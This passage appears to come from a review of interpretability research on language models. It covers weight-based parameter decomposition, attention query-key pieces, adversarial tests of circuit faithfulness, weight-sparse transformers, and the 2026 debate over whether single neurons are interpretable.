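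Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by running VPD with half, one, two and four times the original allowance, which gave it from about 19,000 to 156,000 pieces. Each run used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them (by a different criterion from the one that gives 9,972), with about the same loss and the same number of active pieces per token. VPD and its predecessor SPD behaved the same way on toy models and on a smaller language model trained on simple stories. The transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all their features, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000. The VPD and SPD results are good evidence that the network determines the number of pieces, rather than the size of the allowance. The number presumably still depends on other choices, such as the strength of the importance penalty.

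### How query and key pieces combine

The decomposition adds most to earlier methods in how it describes attention. Attribution graphs based on transcoders take attention patterns as given, and most other work treats a head as a single unit. VPD splits a layer's query matrix into pieces, each of which reads one direction from the residual stream and can write to the queries of all six heads at once.

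Suppose query piece $c$ reads along $v_c$ and writes $u_c^h$ to head $h$, and key piece $d$ reads along $r_d$ and writes $w_d^h$. The query is a sum over query pieces and the key is a sum over key pieces, so their dot product is a sum over pairs. The score that head $h$ at position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$\text{score}^h_{ij} = \sum_{c,d} (v_c\cdot x_i)\,\big(u_c^h\cdot R_{i-j}\,w_d^h\big)\,(r_d\cdot x_j).$$

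The first factor measures how strongly the query piece responds to the token at $i$, and the last measures how strongly the key piece responds to the token at $j$. The middle factor depends only on the weights and the distance between the tokens. Its matrix $R_{i-j}$ is a rotation that encodes this distance.

For example, suppose the query piece's response is 2 and the key piece's is 3. If the middle factor is 0.5 for neighbouring tokens and −0.1 for tokens ten apart, the pair adds 3 to the score of the previous token and subtracts 0.6 from the score of the token ten places back. The second layer uses 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, which makes 720 pairs for each head. Researchers can calculate the middle factor for every pair without running the model on any text.

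### One behaviour, several heads

Like many language models, this one has a head that mostly attends to the previous token. The head is in the second layer and gives that token about 60% of its attention on average. Other heads in the layer also give the previous token a substantial share of their attention.

The largest query piece and the largest key piece in the layer seem to be responsible for attention to recent tokens. The query piece is important at 96.7% of token positions and the key piece at 99.8%. In several heads, the middle factor for this pair is strongly positive at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query piece made almost no difference. Subtracting only this pair's contribution from the scores also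 eliminated most of the attention to recent tokens.

Here the weights and the interventions support the same account. The middle factor predicts which distances should matter, and removing the piece has the predicted effect. Researchers who treated heads as the units would probably have labelled one head the "previous token head" and missed that the same pair of pieces produces the behaviour in the others.

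It is less clear why the model uses several heads for this. Each head can read only part of the residual stream, so several heads might copy more information from the previous token than one could. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions that the heads read from and found about as much overlap as between random matrices, or slightly less. This fits the explanation, but they consider it weak evidence.

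The same query piece also takes part in a different behaviour. Another key piece responds mainly to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and is important at 16% of positions. It interacts with the query piece most strongly at longer distances, so together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. One head can attend to boundaries many tokens back, while others mostly attend to closer ones. The query piece's effect therefore depends on which key pieces respond.

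A third case shows why a piece can respond strongly and still not matter. One query piece responds to most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", but it is usually important in "it is" and "there is" and not in "she is". In the formula, a query piece's response contributes to the attention scores only if a matching key piece also responds. Two key pieces match this one. One responds to "it", and the other responds mostly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Neither responds to "she", so removing the query piece in "she is" hardly changes the attention scores.

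The two pairs seem to help the model recognise phrases such as "there is a problem" and "it is unusual", which tend to be followed by different kinds of text. But they are crude detectors, because a verb late in a passage often attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. If we described this mechanism only as detecting a grammatical construction, we would wrongly predict that it does not respond in these cases.

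### The princess and her crown

To follow a prediction through all four layers, Bushnaq and colleagues drew attribution graphs with pieces of the original weights as their nodes. The influence of an earlier piece $c'$ on a later piece $c$ is

$$\text{attr}(c'\to c) = \left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{\!*} a_{c'}\; g_{c'},$$

where $a$ is the amount a piece reads from the activations and $g$ is its importance. The star means that the gradient leaves out any effect that passes through other pieces. As in APD, a gradient can be a poor guide to what would happen if a piece were missing.

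Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Even a short prompt like this one needs hundreds of pieces, so Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a smaller set that is enough for this one word. With an adversary varying the other pieces during the search, the result had 150 pieces. The two strongest contributions to "her" in this graph come from different pathways:

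1. Pieces in the first MLP layer respond to "princess". In the last attention layer, a value piece reads the result at "princess", and an output piece writes information about gender at "lost". The query and key pieces involved are active almost everywhere, so this is ordinary attention to the previous token.
2. Other pieces in the first MLP layer respond to "lost" as a verb. Two pieces in the third MLP layer read this and raise the scores of pronouns that could follow.

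The first pathway provides the gender, and the second makes a pronoun likely. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the first pathway's output piece from the full model, the model's top prediction changed to "his". A piece in the second pathway distinguishes verbs from other uses of the same word. In "I'd like to do something like this", its importance is 1 at the first "like" and 0 at the second.

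Some pieces are less specific. One that passes on the gender of "princess" responds to female names and text about women, but also in other contexts, some of them scientific. The graph for "The prince lost" has 160 pieces, including 95 of the 150 from the princess graph at the same positions. It lacks the pathway for female gender. The pieces that replace that pathway respond in both male and female contexts, but more often in male ones, so "his" may be the default when nothing indicates otherwise.

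### Six pieces or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues then repeated the search without an adversary, keeping only what the model needs to predict "her" when everything else is missing. This left six pieces, which match the main steps of the two pathways almost exactly. The table gives the probability of "her" for both sets. (The original model gives 0.586.)

| Pieces kept | All others removed | Random amounts of the others | Amounts chosen by an adversary |
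|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

An adversary that took only four optimisation steps reduced the probability the six-piece explanation gave to "her" to almost nothing, even though the explanation is excellent by the usual standards. It is short and easy to understand, and it predicts the right word more confidently than the model does. The same six pieces also still predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess".

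Six pieces of the model are enough to produce "her" if we delete all the others. The full model also contains pieces that favour other words, and further pieces that suppress their effect. If we keep the six and some of the pieces that favour other words, but delete the ones that suppress them, the model no longer produces "her". The six pieces alone therefore don't explain why the full model produces "her".

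The six pieces would pass the usual faithfulness test for circuits, which removes everything else in one fixed way. Random removal is also too weak a test. A search that used random masks found 14 pieces for the same prompt, and the adversary again reduced the probability of "her" to below 0.0005. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the problem probably affects any method that finds subnetworks by masking without an adversary, which includes much of the published work on circuits. Such circuits may still identify real pathways, as the six pieces appear to do, but their small size is not evidence that the model's computation is equally simple.

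The larger graph also calls for caution. The adversary worked on a single prompt, so some of the additional 144 pieces may only guard against chance noise. When the graph's pieces run alone, they also give "her" a probability of 1.000, well above the model's 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues treat this kind of excess as a sign that the smaller graphs are unfaithful, and the same standard seems fair here. The search rewarded a high probability for "her" rather than a match with the model, so it did little to preserve pieces that favour other words. Bushnaq and colleagues do not claim to understand the whole graph, and the drop in the probability of "her" to 0.443 under the adversary indicates that even 150 pieces leave something out.

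### Closing a bracket in two steps

The second case study has stronger evidence for steps that depend on one another. After "< u , v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.547, which requires carrying information about the opening bracket across three tokens. The graph has 158 pieces, most of which seem to specialise in brackets and other paired symbols.

In the second layer, the pairs of pieces for recent tokens and for text boundaries direct attention from "v" back to the opening bracket. The value and output pieces then add information to the stream at "v", including that an angle bracket is still open. In the third layer, two query pieces read the stream at "v", and at least one responds partly to what the second layer added. They match key pieces that respond to opening brackets, quotation marks and similar symbols. The third layer then copies more specific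 information about which kind of bracket needs closing.

So the two attention layers work partly in series, with the first result helping to determine where the next layer attends. They also work partly in parallel, since the third layer's queries also depend on the first MLP layer. The evidence for the order comes mostly from the attributions, but removing pieces from the full model supports the division of labour:

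| Pieces removed from the full model | Probability of the closing angle bracket |
|---|---|
| None | 0.547 |
| Second layer's attention output pieces | 0.015 |
| Third layer's attention output pieces | 0.02 |
| Last layer's attention output pieces, except one | 0.498 |
| The strongest MLP piece in the last layer | 0.158 |
| The strongest MLP piece in the third layer | 0.243 |
| Both of these MLP pieces | 0.046 |

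Without the third layer's attention pieces, the model still predicts a bracket but has lost the information about which kind. The probability of a closing round bracket rises from 0.079 to 0.279, and the probability of a closing square bracket rises from 0.015 to 0.075. The exception in the last layer is a piece that seems to set the general size of the activations. Removing it ruins the prediction, but that probably reveals little about brackets.

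These removals also provide a check on the adversarial test. Bushnaq and colleagues deleted the second layer's attention output pieces from the graph and ran only the pieces that were left. The closing bracket still had a probability of about 1.000, which would suggest that the second layer is unnecessary. When an adversary varied the pieces outside the graph, the probability fell to 0.021. Removing the same pieces from the full model, with no adversary, lowers it to 0.015. The adversarial test therefore correctly showed that the full model needs these pieces, which the gentler test missed. This is only one comparison, but the result can't be dismissed as an adversary exploiting noise.

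In this account, none of the queries seemed to depend on the comma, which suggested that the model might predict a closing bracket straight after "u". It does, and the bracket is still its top prediction, though with a lower probability of 0.119. The model does not predict a closing bracket directly after the comma, and the attention mechanism alone would not explain this.

### Editing a step by hand

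If a rank-one piece implements a step of the form "when this is present, write that", changing its write direction should change what the model does without changing the condition that triggers the step. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons such as ":)" and ";)", trying to make the model complete all of them with "o", as in the surprised face ":o". A rule triggered by every colon would not work, because most colons in text are not part of emoticons.

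In the matrix leading out of the third layer's neurons, they found six pieces that respond to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the one they chose as responding to punctuation marks that start an emoticon. They replaced its write direction $u_c$ with the direction that raises the score of "o", which changes the matrix to

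$$W' = W - \big(u_c + \alpha\,\hat u_o\big)\,v_c^{\top}.$$

Here $v_c$ is the read direction, $\hat u_o$ is the unit vector in the direction for "o", and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because this piece's reading is negative when an emoticon starts. For example, with a reading of −2 and $\alpha = 3$, the edited piece adds 6 along the direction for "o".

The edit worked, but ordinary training worked better when it had enough examples. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit with LoRA adapters, small low-rank matrices added to an existing weight matrix. They trained the adapters to predict "o" after the start of an emoticon while changing other predictions as little as possible. With 947 training examples, an adapter had fewer side effects than the hand edit, both within 20 tokens of an emoticon and in text generally. With 10 examples, it had fewer side effects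 near emoticons but more elsewhere. The decomposition also helped the adapters, since their training examples came from places where the chosen piece was important.

Bushnaq and colleagues say they cherry-picked the task because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted entirely to emoticons. Most behaviours, including the choice of "her", involve pieces that also do other things. They add that this was the first editing technique they tried, and that the last layer may turn the new write direction into unwanted side effects. The experiment is best seen as a test of one piece. It confirms that its read direction picks out emoticons well enough to control what the model does next, and that someone can choose the new behaviour without training examples.

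### Decomposing only part of a model

A model with 67 million parameters is tiny by current standards, and decomposing a much larger one would take far more computation. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) proposes decomposing only the mechanisms that a model uses on chosen inputs. Sharkey also managed the original project, so the paper's results do not independently confirm the earlier findings.

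Running the ordinary method on the chosen inputs alone works poorly because a few prompts produce activations in only a few directions, and the pieces can take arbitrary values in all the others. Removing a piece could then have unpredictable effects on other text. Targeted decomposition therefore trains on two streams of data. On the chosen inputs, an adversary can remove the remainder, so the pieces have to reproduce the output without it. On ordinary text, the remainder stays in full and handles whatever the pieces do not. The importance penalty applies to both streams, which favors putting mechanisms that the chosen inputs never use into the remainder.

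On the toy network with 100 functions, choosing three inputs produced exactly the three matching pieces, in about 500 training steps instead of 2,500. On the four-layer language model, Vigouroux and Sharkey chose two prompts that are very common in Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". They found 77 pieces for the two prompts together. When they ran the decomposition on each prompt separately, 69 of the 77 had a close match. Of these, 18 matched a piece for numpy only, 19 for pandas only and 32 for both.

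Runs with different random seeds also agreed well, especially on the read directions, but two full decompositions of the same model agreed less. When Bushnaq and colleagues matched each piece with its closest counterpart in another run, the average cosine similarity was 0.48 for write directions and 0.51 for read directions, where 1 means identical directions. A mechanism of rank two or more can be split in many equally valid ways, so two runs can disagree without either having failed. Because of this disagreement, a single piece from one run may not be a natural unit of the model.

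The largest test extracted the parts of the four-layer model used for CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. This took about 7% as much computing as the full decomposition and yielded 1,638 pieces. With only these pieces running, the model's predictions on CSS diverged from the original model's by about 0.6. On every other language tested, the divergence was at least 2, and in English the model mostly repeated "the".

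Many of the 1,638 pieces are also active outside CSS, so Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for pieces that are rarely active elsewhere. One responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Another helps predict units such as "px" after a number. Removing these pieces made predictions worse on CSS and left predictions on other languages almost unchanged.

Vigouroux and Sharkey also applied the method to a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings, about three times as many as the four-layer model. For the numpy and pandas prompts, the method found 248 pieces. Some affected only one of the two completions, and removing them erased that completion while changing predictions on other text by less than 0.01. When they decomposed the model on the two prompts alone, without ordinary text, every piece they removed had large side effects.

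They then swapped the write directions of a numpy piece and a pandas piece in one attention layer, did the same with another such pair in the next MLP layer, and adjusted the sizes to match. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". It did the same inside longer pieces of code, but still predicted "np" and "pd" normally in unrelated contexts. They tried only these two pairs. The swap is better evidence than the removals because the training procedure tests the effect of removing pieces, but never of changing what they write. There would be little reason for the swap to work so precisely if the read and write directions did not correspond to separate parts of a real step.

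However, a memorised three-word phrase is an easy target, and the pieces depend on which inputs the researcher chooses. On the same two prompts, the full decomposition of the four-layer model uses 1,708 pieces, while the targeted version uses only 77. The targeted version uses fewer partly because pieces that are always active together on the chosen inputs can merge into one. The results also do not address the criticism of full decompositions in *Weights Read and Write Features*, because Vigouroux and Sharkey left most of the 12-layer model undivided.

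Duplicate mechanisms are a problem for both versions of the method. If a model can produce the same output in two ways, the importance penalty favours keeping only one. In the targeted version, the other can end up in the remainder. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy transformer with two attention layers, each able to copy a number on its own, and the decomposition missed many of the duplicated pieces. A rough test found no sign of this for numpy and pandas but some for CSS. Someone using the method to erase dangerous knowledge from a model could therefore remove every piece it found and still leave a working copy.

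## Networks trained to be readable, and the case for single neurons

Parameter decomposition is a way to find separate steps in a network that wasn't trained to keep them apart. Another approach is to train the network so that its steps stay separate. If ordinary weights are hard to read because many steps share them, limiting a network to very few nonzero weights might keep its steps separate enough for people to read directly. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, training transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero.

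### Training with almost no connections

The training is ordinary gradient descent, except that after every update the procedure keeps the largest entries in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. It starts with every weight in use and gradually lowers the number it keeps. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 ends up nonzero. A milder rule keeps about a quarter of the activations nonzero at the points where the layers read, write and compute.

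Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which Gao and colleagues call channels. The choice of coordinates matters here, unlike in an ordinary transformer, because rotating the stream would replace most of the zeros in the weight matrices with nonzero values. Training also discourages spreading a concept over many channels, because that would use up scarce connections.

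To see whether separate steps appeared, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue some Python code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to follow a variable's name with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether an earlier line made the variable a set or a string. For each task, they fixed most of the model's neurons and channels at their average activations and searched for the fewest they could leave active while keeping the loss at 0.15, which means a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. The neurons and channels left active form the circuit, and its size is the number of nonzero weights that connect them.

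The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted ordinary code equally well. Removing only the circuit from the sparse model made it much worse at the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. But fixing the rest of the network at its average values is a fairly lenient test. The six pieces for "The princess lost" passed a similar test and then failed an adversarial one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their test is an imperfect measure of faithfulness.

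The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Making more of the weights zero while keeping their total number constant gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the network wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improves both, because the connections are spread over more neurons and each neuron has fewer of them. Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect to train a frontier model this way.

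### Closing a string with nine weights

The circuit for closing a string has nine weights. It uses two neurons in the first MLP layer and one attention head in a later layer:

1. The first neuron detects quotation marks. It is positive for an opening mark of either kind.
2. The second neuron tells the two kinds apart. It is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. The head uses the first neuron's activation as its key. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark.
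4. The head uses the second neuron's activation as its value and copies it to the last token. A positive value favours a double mark and a negative value favours a single one.

This is close to what people hoped for when they compared a network to a compiled program. Each neuron holds a variable with a clear meaning, and each weight connects two such variables. The two neurons and the head's channels connect to the rest of the network through 41 weights, so most of their connections are part of other computations.

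A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One channel detects opening brackets, and a head that attends equally to every earlier token averages that channel's values. Suppose the channel is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. After ten tokens, the average is 0.1 in a flat list, which has one opening bracket, and 0.2 in a nested list, which has two. A later head attends to the list only if this average is high enough. Otherwise it attends to an attention sink, a default target for when nothing else scores highly.

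This procedure has a flaw, because an average depends on length as well as on the number of brackets. Forty tokens into the nested list, the average is only 0.05, lower than for the short flat list. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. When they put an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets. These predictions are better evidence than the size of the circuit, because the complete model made the errors and someone who knew only that it could count brackets would have had no reason to expect them.

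The third circuit determines whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the token where the code assigns its value. When the name comes up again, a later head finds that token by matching the name and copies the type. This is the same two-step method as an induction head.

Gao and colleagues chose these three tasks because their circuits looked simple. Each took about a day, including removing by hand parts that the search had left in. They are confident about the string circuit and reasonably confident about the bracket circuit, where six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. They doubt that anyone could trace the bracket circuit without starting from the task.

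### Describing one weight at a time

A circuit explains what a weight does for one task, but the same weight may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short description could cover everything a weight is used for. They studied weights in the MLP layers of four networks: one of the sparse models from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model that Drori trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model.

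They set each weight to zero in turn and recorded where the network's predictions changed most. They gave these places, with eight tokens of context on either side, to a language model, which wrote short Python functions meant to identify them. One weight, for example, mattered when the current token was "import" or "from". They collected about 100 candidate functions for each weight and kept the highest-scoring one.

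The score tests whether the weight matters where the function says it does and nowhere else. Let $L_0$ be the network's normal loss, $L_{\varnothing}$ its loss with the weight deleted everywhere, and $L_f$ its loss with the weight present only where the function $f$ is true. Then

$$\text{recovery} = 1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_{\varnothing}-L_0}.$$

The "inverse" is the same quantity with the weight present only where $f$ is false. The score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse, and a description passes at 0.75. Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it at the described places reduces the rise to 0.0001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else instead reduces the rise only to 0.0008, the inverse is 0.2. The score is then 0.8, so the description passes. A description may cover at most half of all positions, which excludes the useless description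 "always". A random description would score no more than about 0.5.

A description can also fit one sample of text by luck, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored it again on new text. Their strictest test uses ten further samples and requires the average score to pass reliably. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed:

| Network | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
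| Sparse, Python (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract gives a share of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which is within the range of these results but matches neither test on new text. The strictest test, which seems the best guide, gives 10 to 15%. The gap between sparse and dense networks is better supported than either estimate, because it appeared at every threshold and with each of the four language models that wrote descriptions, although the choice of language model changed the shares by up to about 30 percentage points.

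Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but this includes the weights that are zero. In a network where 99% of the weights are zero, only ten of every 1,000 do anything, and one or two of those ten pass the strictest test.

Some of the weights without a description hardly matter. Deleting them changes the loss by less than one part in a million, which is too little to measure reliably. About a quarter of the weights with a large effect pass. Other weights without a description may have a clear use that the Python functions cannot express, such as responding when a phrase refers to a person. One weight in a string-closing circuit stops the model from closing a string too early. Its best score was −0.98 when the functions could use only the current token, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes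 a string, and rose to 0.83 when they could look back eight tokens. So the shares are probably underestimates, though some of the remaining weights may have several unrelated uses.

Even a perfect score shows only when a weight matters. A mechanistic description must also include what the weight contributes at those places.

### From sparse networks to ordinary ones

A network with few connections may learn different algorithms from one with many. Zhong and colleagues found that changing the attention in a small transformer seemed to replace one method of modular addition with another, and removing 99.9% of the weights is a much bigger change. A sparse network might not learn a procedure that needs many connections, even if ordinary networks use it.

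There is some evidence that sparse and dense networks are similar. Both predict mostly the same tokens poorly, and the long lists that make the sparse model miscount brackets also cause errors in dense models of similar ability. The second result suggests that dense models also average over the context. But other procedures could fail on long lists too, and nobody has traced the dense model's circuit in the same detail.

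Gao and colleagues also tried to connect the two directly. They trained a sparse model together with bridges that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model before every attention and MLP layer. Training rewarded good predictions when the computation switched from one model to the other partway through. They then gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type as if the mark had been single, and translated that change into the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar change to a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

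This shows that the dense model has a direction that affects which mark it chooses. It is weaker evidence that the dense model follows the same steps, because training pushed the sparse model and the bridges to match the dense model. Sutter and colleagues' parasite features show that a trained map can also connect things that are separate in the model.

### One main job per neuron

Very few individual weights in dense networks can be described reliably, but neurons may still be describable, because a neuron adds up thousands of weighted inputs and the total can have a clear meaning even if no single term does. Several studies in 2026 argue that neurons in ordinary language models are much easier to understand than most researchers had thought. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set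 of units as sparse autoencoder features, and used the neurons to trace circuits without training a substitute for them.

The boldest case for single neurons came in October, in Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, helped popularise the opposite view in 2020 with the example of an image neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects V shapes. It also responds to fox faces and pool tables but not, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The other well-known example was a car feature that seemed to be spread across several dog neurons. Cammarata reports that no later neuron uses that combination, so the network was not storing the car there.

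For language models, the estimate is that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. The poles come from the way modern neurons work. Many of them multiply two readings of the residual stream $x$:

$$y = \sigma(x\cdot g)\,(x\cdot u)\,v.$$

The first reading acts as a gate, and $\sigma$ keeps it close to zero unless $x\cdot g$ is large and positive. The second reading can have either sign, so the neuron can add its write direction $v$ or subtract it. Cammarata judges the positive and negative activations separately, which is reasonable because they push the stream in opposite directions. But a neuron with two unrelated jobs, one at each pole, then counts as two poles with one understandable job each. If 10% of poles have more than one job or none that anyone understands, between 10% and 20% of neurons have at least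 one such pole.

The figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that it depends on how much weight one gives to weak activations and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to stories about other voyages. Cammarata explains many such cases as growth during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This history makes the neuron's responses understandable, but someone who knew only that it detected "iy" would not predict that it would detect "do it yourself".

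In 2023 Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times reports a new estimate that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures are not directly comparable. The tools improved, but the standard also changed, because Cammarata proposes treating a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that this definition is too loose and that several of the examples still look like mixtures, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

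The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports firmer tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with many small MLPs in each layer that uses only some of them for any one token. The researchers grouped each neuron's activations by which earlier parts of the model cause them and which later parts use them. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons. Using these, a judge model was 95% accurate at telling passages that activate a neuron from random text, though this test is easy because most random text has nothing to do with a given neuron. In a harder test, activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The 73% figure is for strong activations, where the descriptions work best.

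Strong activations account for most of the model's performance. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations on each input raised the loss by only 2.9%. But in the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a rise of that size would correspond to losing between 18% and 73% of the training compute. Although the two models are too different for an exact conversion, we can't dismiss the weak activations as noise.

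In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. They checked their interpretations by switching neurons off and by moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

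One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output is the same in both cases, but it responds to at least two kinds of input, and a description that mentioned only one would not be enough to predict when the neuron is active.

### A neuron's job and the rest of the computation

Parameter decomposition assumes that neurons and heads are often poor units, both because a neuron can take part in several mechanisms and because a mechanism can be spread over several neurons. The new findings are evidence against the first reason, at least in its strong form, where the mixtures are arbitrary. They are much weaker evidence against the second. Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons mostly represent related concepts, so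 people can interpret them individually, but no single neuron contains the fact. Braun and colleagues had this kind of case in mind when they proposed a vector that gathers the scattered weights for "the sky is blue".

The same goes for the arithmetic neurons in Llama3-8B, which each have a clear function but produce an answer only in combination. Even in the sparse network, closing a string takes two neurons and an attention head. Knowing what each neuron does gives us many of the variables Olah asked for, but someone still has to work out the instructions that connect them.

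A single label for a neuron can also leave out the steps that produce its activation. In Drori's sparse model, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined a neuron that looks like a detector for verbs of speech, such as "whispered" and "announced". It has 86 nonzero input weights, and they sorted the 20 with the largest effects into five groups. Some raise the activation for verbs of speech, some lower it for verbs of thought, such as "believed", which the network might otherwise treat as verbs of speech, and others respond to punctuation. Not all 20 descriptions passed the test, so the grouping is partly a matter of judgement.

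Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim prefer raw weights to the pieces from a decomposition because those pieces might reflect the method that found them rather than the model. This is an advantage for sparse networks, though the pressure toward readable parts is still present, applied during training instead of analysis. For dense networks, their results rule out using raw weights for now, and they see parameter decomposition as one possible source of better units.

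The neuron studies also concern MLP layers, while the decomposition of the four-layer model contributed most in the attention layers, where one piece can act through several heads. A readable set of MLP neurons would not help describe computation spread across heads.

How useful it is to know a neuron's main job depends on the task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons chosen from their descriptions steer a model about as well as trained methods. These neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An incomplete description of a neuron can be enough for uses like these. Ruling out a dangerous behaviour is harder. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's worry that a neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different in combination with a neuron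 for socks.

Researchers could make the dispute over units more concrete by comparing the two kinds of unit in one model. If single neurons are the natural units of an MLP layer, most pieces of the matrix leading into it should write to just one neuron, and most pieces of the matrix leading out should read from just one. If mechanisms are spread across neurons, the pieces should combine many neurons in stable patterns. The comparison would need several runs of the decomposition, because a combination that changes with the random seed could be an artifact of the method.

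## Testing a finished description

Choosing the right units, whether neurons or rank-one pieces, settles which parts of a network a description is about. Someone still has to explain how those parts compute. For any one part, a full mechanistic description would have to answer five questions:

1. What does it read from earlier activations?
2. What does it write?
3. On which inputs does the network need it?
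4. How does it combine with other parts, both at nonlinearities and across token positions?
5. Over which inputs do the other four answers hold?

Most existing descriptions answer only one or two of these. For example, the Python functions that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim collected for single weights answer only the third.

### One query piece, question by question

The query piece that responds to linking verbs, in the second layer of the four-layer model, is one of the better-described parts of any language model. The table lists what Bushnaq and colleagues found about it and what a full description would still need.

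| Question | Answer so far | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | A direction that is strong at most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems" | How the first layer produces this direction |
| What it writes | Part of the query, mainly for one of the layer's six heads and weakly for a second | Little |
| When the model needs it | Mostly when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb | A rule that covers the exceptions |
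| How it combines | With two key pieces, through the softmax | What later layers do with the result |
| Where this holds | Text like the training data | Other kinds of text |

Most of the difficulty is hidden in the fourth row. When the query piece meets a matching key piece, the pair adds to one token's attention score, but how much this changes the token's share of attention depends on all the other scores, which vary from sentence to sentence. If the pair adds 2 to the score, a token that would have received 5% of the attention gets 28%, while a token that would have received 90% gets 98.5%.

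Another set of pieces, the value pieces, determines what the head then copies. When either key piece is important, the same four value pieces are the most likely to be important too. A fifth tends to be important only when the key piece for "there" is. These value pieces seem to carry information about both grammar and content, and they are not confined to particular heads. Bushnaq and colleagues did not trace what later layers do with this information, so the description stops partway through the computation.

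Their automatic grouping method can't fill this gap. It groups pieces that are important at the same token position, but a query piece and the key piece it matches often act at different positions.

### Influence and computation

The attribution graphs for "The princess lost" and the angle bracket follow information through every layer, but nobody could calculate the model's output from one without also having the model. An attribution graph records how strongly each piece influenced later ones on one prompt, and leaves out the functions that turn earlier values into later ones. A computational graph includes those functions, so someone can run it on a new input.

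An attribution graph for the network that computes $b + \text{ReLU}(a-b)$ can be correct on one input but predict the wrong output on another. On $a=5$ and $b=3$, the graph would show $a$ contributing 5 to the neuron, $b$ contributing −3 to it, and the neuron and $b$ contributing 2 and 3 to the output. If we apply the same connection strengths to $a=3$ and $b=5$, the neuron contributes −2 and the output is 3, but the network's answer is 5. The graph doesn't show that the neuron replaces negative values with 0, which is the step that lets the network find the maximum.

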